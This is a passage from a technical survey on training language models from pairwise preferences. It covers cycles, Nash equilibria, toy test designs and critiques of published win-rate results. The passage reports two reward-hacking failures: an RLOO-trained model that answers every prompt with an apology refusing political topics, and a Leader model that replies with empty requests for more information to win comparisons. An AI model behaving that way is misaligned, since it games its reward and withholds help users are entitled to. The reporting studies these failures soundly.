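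Each run lasted 3,000 rounds from a uniform start, with half the comparisons drawn from the current policy (λ = 0.5). Chen and colleagues measured how much each option's probability varied over time on the cyclic matrices, and the entropy of the final policy on the transitive ones. On average, variation rose with α (the weight of the current policy in the next reference) and with λ/τ, but it differed a lot between matrices. Entropy fell towards zero as either parameter rose. However, when they varied λ separately, more on-policy sampling slightly increased the final entropy, although their theory treats such sampling as a cause of concentration. One possible reason is that weak options all lose badly to the top one, so comparisons against it do little to separate them.

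For the cyclic example, they report oscillation at two settings, α = 0.45 with λ/τ = 8, and α = 0.9 with λ/τ = 0.4. A stability calculation confirms the first, since small deviations from the resting point grow by about 11% a round. At the second setting, deviations shrink by about 10% a round, and the update brings any two policies closer together (measured in logits), so no starting point can produce a lasting cycle. With α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 4 the policy would oscillate, so the reported 0.4 may have a misplaced decimal point, but nothing published confirms this.

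A run can also converge to a poor policy. The remaining setting, α = 0.45 with λ/τ = 0.4, converges to about 25%, 28%, 27% and 20%. It gives a fifth of its answers to option 4, and option 2 beats it 58% of the time. Neither of the paper's two measures would detect this.

To test the effect of limited data, Chen and colleagues replaced each entry with the average of five simulated labels and drew 50 such datasets. The broad patterns remained, but their timing and size varied between runs. For a 0.731 entry, the majority of five labels is wrong about 12% of the time, so the cycle among options 1, 2 and 3 survives in only about two thirds of datasets. The learner should then move toward the equilibrium of the sampled matrix, and that matrix may have a clear winner.

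### Language models that learn from duels in a prompt

In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested language models as learners without changing their weights. Each model read a description of the task and a summary of past duels, reasoned step by step, and chose the next two options to compare. The models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

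Every instance had a Condorcet winner, including the intransitive ones, where only the other options could form cycles. The test therefore has no case where the right answer is a mixture. Xia and colleagues measured both strong regret, which adds up how far both chosen options fall short of the Condorcet winner, and weak regret, which counts only the better of the two.

GPT-4 Turbo had lower weak regret than the classic dueling-bandit algorithms on the transitive instances, because it quickly found the winner and kept including it in its duels. Its strong regret kept rising because it went on comparing the top few options and never committed to one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed at the task. o1-preview had lower strong regret than GPT-4 Turbo but poor weak regret, since it often paired two inferior options. A learner in this setting commits to an option by dueling it against itself, but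 both o1-preview and GPT-4 Turbo tended to treat self-duels as not allowed, even when told otherwise. GPT-4 Turbo's long-run results got worse on the intransitive instances and when the number of options rose from five to ten.

Xia and colleagues then added a false history in which every other option had beaten the best one ten times. GPT-4 Turbo got stuck on inferior options. A learner that kept sampling evenly would recover quickly, because if the best option wins 70% of its duels against a rival, about 25 real duels would even the record between them. Their remedy alternates the model's suggestions with those of a classic algorithm, Interleaved Filter 2. This method found the best option within 2,000 steps despite the false history.

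### A test procedure

The following procedure takes the useful parts of these designs and adds a check on the destination.

1. Choose a small preference matrix P that separates the target from the likely wrong answers.
2. State the intended target and solve for it before training. Linear programming finds a maximal lottery, IPO has a closed form, and small damped steps towards the best reply find a regularised equilibrium. To check the equilibrium, confirm that log(π/πref) − Pπ/τ has the same value for every option.
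3. Fix µ, τ and πref. Make πref non-uniform in at least one instance, and don't always set µ equal to πref.
4. Train from at least three starting points: πref, the computed target, and a policy that puts nearly everything on a bad option.
5. Record the distance to the target, the win rate conceded to the best opponent, and the probability outside the Smith set.
6. Begin with exact win rates, then repeat with sampled labels, drawing a new dataset for each seed.

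A test that starts the policy only at πref can miss a fault. In an equal cycle with a uniform πref, the policy never moves from there, even at settings where it would oscillate from every other nearby start.

The three measurements need a computed baseline, because a perfectly trained policy doesn't score zero on all of them when τ is positive. In the cycle with win rates 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the maximal lottery concedes 50% to its best opponent. At τ = 0.1 with uniform πref and µ, the regularised equilibrium concedes 53.6% and offline IPO concedes 59.5%. An experimenter who expects 50% would wrongly reject a correct learner. If the target isn't unique, the distance to any one solution is misleading and the conceded win rate is the better measure.

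### Seven instances

The table shows the probabilities of a, b and c, in that order, as rounded percentages. τ is 0.1, and µ and πref are uniform unless stated otherwise. "Equilibrium" means the regularised equilibrium, which INPO and EGPO should reach. All the figures are calculated, not measured in training.

| Instance | Target without penalty | Equilibrium | Offline IPO | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
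| Total order: a beats b 2/3, b beats c 2/3, a beats c 4/5 | always a | 81 / 15 / 4 | 80 / 17 / 4 | a basic bug, such as a reversed label |
| Condorcet winner c isn't the Borda winner: c beats a and b 0.55, a beats b 0.95 | always c | 41 / 5 / 54 | 71 / 4 / 26 | letting a weak option decide between two good ones |
| Equal cycle, each win 2/3, πref = 50 / 25 / 25 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 42 / 23 / 35 | 50 / 25 / 25 | learning nothing and looking right |
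| Unequal cycle: a beats b 0.9, b beats c 0.6, c beats a 0.7 | 14 / 29 / 57 | 28 / 20 / 52 | 52 / 10 / 38 | ranking by average win rate, or ignoring margins |
| The same cycle with b in two wordings | 14 / 29 / 57 | 28 / 20 / 52 | 75 / 8 / 17 | counting texts instead of answers |
| Incomparable pair: a beats its worse copy c 0.8, b is incomparable with both | any mix of a and b | 52 / 40 / 9 | 67 / 24 / 9 | treating a win over a copy as a win over b |
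| Unobserved pairs: a beats b 0.7, nobody compared c | depends on attitude to risk | 49 / 14 / 37 if the gaps are filled with 1/2 | 67 / 9 / 24 | letting the starting point or the model invent the answer |

In the duplicated-option row, µ is uniform over the four texts, but the two wordings of b split b's original third of πref. The table adds the two wordings' probabilities together. The correct answer is then the same as in the row above. IPO's answer changes because b now makes up half of the opponents in µ. A test that also gave each wording a full share of πref would move the regularised equilibrium too, and the experimenter couldn't tell which change was responsible.

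For the incomparable pair, the right reference is the Schwartz set (a and b), because a learner could always play c without leaving the Smith set. As τ falls, the regularised equilibrium approaches an even split between a and b, but IPO approaches playing only a, which drops b even though nothing beats it.

For the unobserved pairs, the experimenter has to choose the target. The worst-case hedge plays a and c with probability 1/2 each, while a pessimistic learner always plays a. One check is to train twice with the same πref but different starting probabilities for c. If the final probability of c changes, the data didn't determine it. IPO fails this check because c does not appear in its loss.

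### Telling apart the ways a learner can miss

#### A wrong optimum or slow training

If a run ends some distance from the computed target, the quickest way to diagnose the problem is to look at the run that started at the target. If exact updates move that policy away, either the method has a different resting point or the target was miscalculated, and more training won't help. If the policy stays put, the target is a resting point and the other runs may not have reached it.

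The five learners include an example of each. Nash-MD with a fixed blend drifts away from the equilibrium and settles on the same slightly different policy from every start, at any small learning rate. Online IPO has the correct resting point, but a run that starts with almost no probability on a good option can barely change for a long time. Running more steps or drawing the pairs differently fixes this.

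For a method with a fixed loss, such as offline IPO or DPO, the experimenter can also evaluate the loss at the target. If it is lower there than at the final policy, training hasn't finished. If it is higher, the target doesn't minimise the loss. Game-based learners have no fixed loss because the opponent moves, so the experimenter has to use the duality gap instead. A gap that keeps shrinking indicates slow training, and one that levels off above zero indicates convergence to the wrong policy. A gap that rises and falls indicates a cycle. It then helps to measure the average of the past policies too, because only that average converges under the unpenalised self-play update.

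Estimating the required training time helps before blaming the method for a poor result. At τ = 0.01 and η = 0.02, EGPO is guaranteed to reduce the distance by only 18% in 1,000 steps, so a correct implementation could look like a failure after a run of that length.

#### A wrong method or a different target

Methods can also disagree because they aim at different things. Pásztor and colleagues compare solution concepts on a cycle produced by three groups of judges, with rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. They work out the solutions by algebra, not by training a policy on the matrix. Suppose the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the judges. Then a beats b with probability 0.65, b beats c with 0.75 and c beats a with 0.60. With no penalty, the established targets are:

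| Method's aim | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, all pairs compared equally | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional rule of Kim and colleagues | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Four correct implementations would give four different policies. If c beats the Leader 60% of the time on this matrix, that does not show that training failed, because the Leader is designed to play the option with the best worst case. Likewise, the proportional rule's much lower win rate in the film-ranking experiment by Kim and colleagues was a consequence of its aim.

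The experimenter should therefore calculate every plausible target in advance and compare each run with all of them. If a policy matches its stated target, the implementation passes, even if the target is a bad choice for the application. If it matches a different target, the method may not do what its designers think. For example, if a learner meant to find the maximal lottery always plays b on this matrix, it is probably ranking options by Borda score. If the policy matches none of the targets, the experimenter should look for a bug, a sampling problem or unfinished training.

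### What toy tests cannot show

#### Generalisation across prompts

A bandit has no prompts, so it can't show whether a preference learned on one prompt carries over to another. A language model's training data contain no comparisons for most prompts, so its behaviour on those prompts depends entirely on generalisation. The neural-network runs by Zhou and colleagues don't test this either, because their network takes random noise as input instead of a prompt.

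#### Shared parameters

With one logit per option, raising one option's logit changes the other options' probabilities only through the softmax. In a language model, the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change the answers to another. Averaging preferences over prompts can create a cycle that no single prompt has. A learner could pass a separate test on each prompt, yet a model that can't tell the prompts apart would face the cycle. An experimenter could add such a case to the table by limiting which prompts the policy can distinguish, but that wouldn't measure how much a real network confuses its prompts.

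#### Very large option sets

A 64-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take more than 10³⁰⁰ forms, so no learner can try them all, and nobody can write down the preference matrix P or compute an equilibrium to check the result against. Methods that work on ten options may rely on steps that don't scale. EGPO, for example, samples pairs uniformly. For language models, Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling from the current policy at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. Their bandit results support the uniform version but don't show how closely the approximation matches it.

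Success on a three-option test is also weak evidence that a learner explores well, because the best option is rarely very hard to find. If the best response has a probability of one in a million under the current policy, a learner that draws 100 responses per update will sample it about once every 10,000 updates.

A failure in a toy test is more informative than a success. If a method reaches the wrong policy with exact win rates, one prompt and three options, using it to train a larger model won't fix the objective, though generalisation might hide the fault.

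## Evidence from real preference data and language models

In a bandit test, the experimenter chooses the preference matrix, but the matrix of real judges is unknown, so researchers have to estimate how often it contains a cycle or lacks a Condorcet winner. Published rates range from under 2% of prompts to more than half, partly because studies compare different numbers of responses and use different judges.

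### How often cycles occur

Pásztor and colleagues found the highest rate of preference cycles, with at least one in 57% of validation prompts. They built their judge from HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people had scored on the same five attributes as HelpSteer. They trained one reward model for each attribute and had the five models vote on every pair of responses, counting simpler and shorter answers as better. For each prompt they compared 20 responses, five from each of four language models, and looked for a cycle of any length.

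Even if only one triple in 2,000 is cyclic, 57% of prompts can contain a cycle, because twenty responses contain 1,140 triples. When every pair has a winner, any cycle implies a cycle of three. A third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles. If chains of wins lead from each of six responses to every other, those responses contain at least ten cycles, so in these prompts no group connected in this way has more than five members. For a few prompts, however, the five models agree on nothing like a ranking. About 2.5% of prompts had at least 1,000 cycles each, and 94% of the nearly 19 million cycles in the dataset pass through ten or more responses.

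Some of these cycles may come from errors in the reward models. If the helpfulness, correctness and coherence models agreed on every pair, their three votes would always win and no cycle could form. A cycle therefore requires those three to disagree on some pair, and each of them picks the response that people scored higher only 59% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The low rate comes from the HelpSteer matrices that Chen and colleagues built for their bandit tests, where 118 of 7,497 prompts (1.6%) had a cycle. They used only four responses per prompt, which gives four triples, and a different rule for combining the attributes, so the two figures can't be compared.

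Zhang and colleagues measured how often a language model's judgments contain a cycle of any length, and how often they leave no response that is preferred to all the others. They took 100 held-out prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset that gives each prompt a checklist of requirements for a good answer. They generated several responses to each prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had Qwen3-14B compare them. Both problems affected a large share of prompts once there were enough responses. They became less common when the judge assessed one checklist item at a time, but neither disappeared. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

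The missing-winner rate matters more than the cycle rate for choosing a policy, because a cycle among weak responses doesn't change which response is best. A tie between the two best responses also leaves no response that is preferred to all the others, so researchers have to report how they treat ties.

Evidence about people is thinner. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in the MSLR-WEB10k search data, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. The film experiment by Kim and colleagues gives indirect evidence that winners can be missing among films too. Their equilibrium policy beat a random film 77.1% of the time, and their proportional rule at its sharpest did so 77.8% of the time. Both should always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so if they solved for the equilibrium exactly, the difference means that at least some of their 50 sampled matrices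 had none. Individual confusion can't be the cause, because each of the 1,297 people supplied a consistent ranking, but sampling error could be. The 100,000 comparisons were spread over 190 pairs, or about 526 per pair. With that many comparisons, a film that 51% of people prefer to another would appear to lose to it about a third of the time.

### Telling a cycle from noise

The 2023 paper that introduced Nash learning reports a preference cycle that is almost certainly noise. Its experiments compared 14 summarisation models, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One Nash-MD model beat the reward-learning model 50.1% of the time, the reward-learning model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model beat that Nash-MD model 50.1% of the time. Distinguishing 50.1% from an even split takes nearly a million comparisons. The cycle also doesn't affect which model is best,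 because a different Nash-MD model beat all 13 rivals.

A simple way to check a suspected cycle is to split the labels in half and see whether the cycle appears in both halves in the same direction. If the three responses are tied, a cycle in one half recurs in the other with probability 1/8. If the cycle is real, each response beats the next two thirds of the time, and each half has 25 labels per pair, it recurs about 88% of the time. This check takes 150 labels for three responses to one prompt, which few datasets have.

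A recurring cycle could still come from judges who disagree with one another or from judges who each contradict themselves. To tell which, researchers have to record who made each comparison, or ask the same judge about all three pairs. The three winning probabilities in the matrix must sum to more than 2 to show, on their own, that some judges contradict themselves.

Zhang and colleagues asked a language-model judge each question five times, showed it the two responses in both orders, and averaged the scores. This removes much of the random variation and the bias towards whichever response comes first. A cycle that remains after this probably reflects a stable pattern in the model's judgments, though that pattern could be a mistake.

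### How thin the data are

Detecting a cycle takes at least three comparisons on the same prompt. In their largest experiment, Kim and colleagues collected one comparison for each of the 52,000 prompts in the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, so no prompt's data could contain a cycle, even if the judges' preferences were cyclic. Comparing every pair among 20 responses to one prompt takes 190 comparisons, or 4,750 labels at 25 per pair.

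Other datasets have more responses but no direct comparisons. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained on UltraFeedback, which has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each response on four aspects. Numerical scores put responses in order, so pairs made by comparing average scores can't form a cycle, even if GPT-4 would have given cyclic preferences when comparing the responses directly.

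This matters for their main subject, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues designed to approach the equilibrium of a general preference matrix. In the practical version, a stronger model reads six candidate answers in one query and rates each from 0 to 6. The method trains on pairs whose ratings differ by enough, so all the pairs for a prompt agree with a single ranking. If the judge's preferences had a cycle, the training data would not show it. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test the handling of intransitive preferences.

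### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that takes both responses as input can represent a cycle. A vote among several scalar models, like the five Pásztor and colleagues used, can also produce one, even though each model's own ranking has no cycles. The same happens with Condorcet's three voters.

A more compact design gives each response two extra numbers, x and y, besides its reward r:

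score(i over j) = r(i) − r(j) + x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j).

The sigmoid of the score is the predicted probability that i beats j. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities sum to 1. For example, the scores form a cycle if all the rewards are zero and a, b and c are equally spaced on a circle of radius 0.894, with x and y as coordinates. Each option's score against the next is then 0.8 × sin 120°, or about 0.693, so each beats the next with probability 2/3.

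The extra term also suggests a way to measure how much a scalar reward misses. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.4 above one half, b beats c by a margin of 0.1 and c beats a by 0.2. These margins sum to 0.7 around the loop, so each contains a purely cyclic part of a third of that, about 0.233. Subtracting it leaves 0.167 for a over b, −0.133 for b over c and −0.033 for c over a. These remainders sum to zero, so scalar scores can reproduce them, and they equal the differences in Borda scores when self-comparisons count as half a win. The cyclic part accounts for 78% of the sum of squared margins.

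However, preferences can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. The 0.55 matrix has a clear ranking, yet the cyclic part accounts for about a third of its squared margins. So if a richer preference model predicts judges' choices better than a scalar one, the scalar model missed something, but not necessarily cycles. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't show whether it missed cycles when each test prompt has only one pair. A better test would hold out all three comparisons of a triple and check whether the richer model predicts the direction of cycles that recur in fresh labels.

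### What training on comparisons as a game gains

All the language-model studies report win rates, and in most of them the judge that scored the results had also supplied the training signal or was closely related to its source.

| Experiment | Trained model | Source of the training signal | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, 2023 | summarisation model | learned preference model | PaLM 2 Large |
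| Pásztor and colleagues, small models | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | vote of five reward models | the same vote |
| Pásztor and colleagues, large model | Llama 3.1 Tulu 3, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 70B | GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 mini |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | mainly GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B | simulated population, GPT-4.1 | simulated population, GPT-4.1 |

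No people scored any of these comparisons. Several of them use AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's answers. Its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge model's bias toward long answers.

#### Games against reward learning

In the 2023 summarisation experiments, the best Nash-MD model beat the reward-learning model 59.8% of the time, while plain self-play beat it only 48.9% of the time. The researchers warned against treating the first figure as proof that Nash-MD is superior, because the game-based methods used a preference model, reward learning used a separately trained reward model, and either of these could have been the better model.

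Pásztor and colleagues compared their Leader and Follower with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises a scalar reward. All three methods started from Qwen2.5-0.5B and ran for 1,000 steps. Nash-MD beat RLOO 60.7% of the time, the Leader beat RLOO 61.3%, and the Leader and Nash-MD tied. The Follower, which sees the Leader's answer and improves it, beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time. On the 1.5B model, Nash-MD beat the Leader 62.3% of the time and was about even with the Follower.

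The comparison with RLOO is not entirely fair, because RLOO maximised the average of the five reward models' scores while the evaluation counted votes. The verbosity and complexity models gave the largest rewards, so RLOO concentrated on those two attributes. RLOO trained on a scalar reward equal to the share of votes won against the starting model would have been a fairer baseline.

#### Changing one part at a time

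Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they removed one part of their method, PROSPER, at a time. PROSPER trains against the worst-case rival on the worst-case checklist item. One reduced version keeps the rival but asks the judge for a single overall comparison. Another keeps the separate items but fixes the rival as πref, so its reward is an ordinary average win rate, like IPO's. The scalar baseline, RLCF, has a language model weight the checklist scores into one reward. These are the win rates for the 7B model, as GPT-5 mini judged them:

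| Version | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Single overall comparison | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The difference between the last two rows is the best available estimate of what an adversarial opponent adds over a fixed one. It is 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts, and about 4 points on AlpacaEval. For the 3B model it is about one point on every measure. Tsai and colleagues report a standard error of up to 1.9 points for a single AlpacaEval win rate, so a one-point gap is well within the noise and a four-point gap is only suggestive.

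PROSPER's large lead over RLCF is partly due to a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation of RLCF scored 17.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while the model released by RLCF's original developers scored 28.1, which is still below PROSPER's score.

PROSPER's rival was also much weaker in practice than in the theory. It was estimated from two sampled reference responses per prompt, so the "worst case" was a reweighting of those two responses. A small gain from this rival doesn't rule out a larger gain from a stronger one.

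#### Direct Nash Optimization

Three rounds of DNO with GPT-4o as teacher raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's ratings with those of a larger open model from the student's own family, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. With GPT-4o as teacher, the average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

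These gains are hard to attribute to the game. GPT-4o rated the candidates and also wrote a reference answer to each prompt, which competed with the student's own answers. Without the reference answers, Llama's win rate was 37.0%, the same as for ordinary offline DPO, though the two runs differed in data and training budget. GPT-4o was also the judge, and Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that judges favour models trained on their own outputs. Each result comes from a single run. Three runs of the full method with the same rating margin, in slightly different training set-ups, scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. That spread is about as large as the effect of removing most of the method's components.

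### Do scalar rewards lose anything that matters?

Cycles may be too rare or too minor to cause trouble. Many of the measured cycles are small, the clearest comparison gives the adversarial rival only a few points, and scalar methods do well on the same benchmarks. Tsai and colleagues quote AlpacaEval figures of 44.7% for SimPO, a relative of DPO with a scalar reward, and 42.6% for the game-based INPO. Both methods trained 8B Llama 3 models, but from different starting points, so the figures show only that the game-based method has no obvious advantage.

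The opposite reading is that a single reward hides real disagreement. The failure of RLOO in Pásztor and colleagues' experiments seems to be an example. The trained model kept giving the same reply, an apology for being unable to discuss political topics. Because the reply was short and simple, it still beat the starting model 59% of the time on average over the five attributes, although it won only 32% of comparisons on helpfulness. When the researchers drew five answers from each model and kept the best for each attribute, the trained model's average win rate fell to 34%, because drawing more copies of the same reply didn't improve its best answer.

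That failure comes mostly from badly scaled rewards, but game-based training can produce it too. When the two players were weighted equally, the 1.5B Leader beat its starting model 85% of the time by answering every prompt with a brief, empty request for more information.

A minority's preferences can also be lost when there is no cycle, because reward maximisation and the maximal lottery both give nothing to a minority of 45%. Kim and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on ten questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated judges choosing among ten colours. DPO won 86% of comparisons with the starting model, but its proportionality score (the achieved α from the film experiment) was zero to four decimal places. Their own method, with sharpness set to zero, won 62% and scored 0.088. On Alpaca-GPT4, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups with different style preferences, the proportional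 method scored 0.50 to DPO's 0.38 and won about as often.

The evidence favours the first reading for raising average win rates, at least with current judges and benchmarks. The training studies average over all prompts, so they provide little evidence about the contested ones, where the choice of target matters most. A researcher could test this with little extra work by grouping prompts by whether the judge's matrix has a Condorcet winner and comparing the methods on each group.

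For prompts where people legitimately disagree, the second reading is right, but cycles are a poor measure of the problem and replacing reward learning with a game doesn't solve it.

### Whether any trained policy reached its target

A higher win rate does not show that a policy has reached its theoretical target, and it can favor the wrong policy. Suppose the starting model plays a, b and c equally often in the 0.55 matrix. "Always a" beats it 63.3% of the time, while "always c", the maximal lottery, beats it only 53.3% of the time. Choosing training settings by win rate against the starting model would therefore select the wrong answer. Pásztor and colleagues chose settings this way for all the methods, including Nash-MD.

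A direct check would be to measure how often a policy loses to its best opponent, as in the bandit tests, but for a language model researchers would have to train that opponent. The Follower provides a rough version of this test. Combined with the Leader, it forms an ordinary policy that answers each prompt without seeing its rival's answer, and this combined policy beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time under the preference model used to train both. So Nash-MD had not reached the unpenalised equilibrium. It could still have been near the penalised one, because with a τ of 0.001 a rival whose KL divergence from πref is 94 or more can win that often even against an exact solution, and the divergence can be that large for long answers.

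The other game-based studies don't measure the distance to an equilibrium. DNO's guarantee applies to a random mixture of the models from every round, but Tsai and colleagues evaluated only individual models. Zhang and colleagues compared PROSPER with a few other trained policies, none of which was trained to exploit it.

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring their own target, since their method aims for proportionality. On the film data, the worst pairwise results average 0.189 over 20 films, which guarantees the zero-sharpness policy a proportionality score of at least 0.26. Its measured score was 0.49. The trained language model scored only 0.088 on a task with ten colours, where a policy that reached the zero-sharpness target exactly would score at least 0.2, because the worst pairwise results can't sum to more than 5.

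The gap is larger at a sharpness of 1. By the published formula, the score should be at least 0.07, but the trained model's was 0.0003. Either the language-model version applies the sharpness on a different scale or training ended far from the intended policy. Sampling error may also have contributed, because 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over ten questions leave only about 22 for each pair of colours on each question. The win rate rose from 62% to 84% as the sharpness increased from 0 to 1, so it did not reveal the gap.
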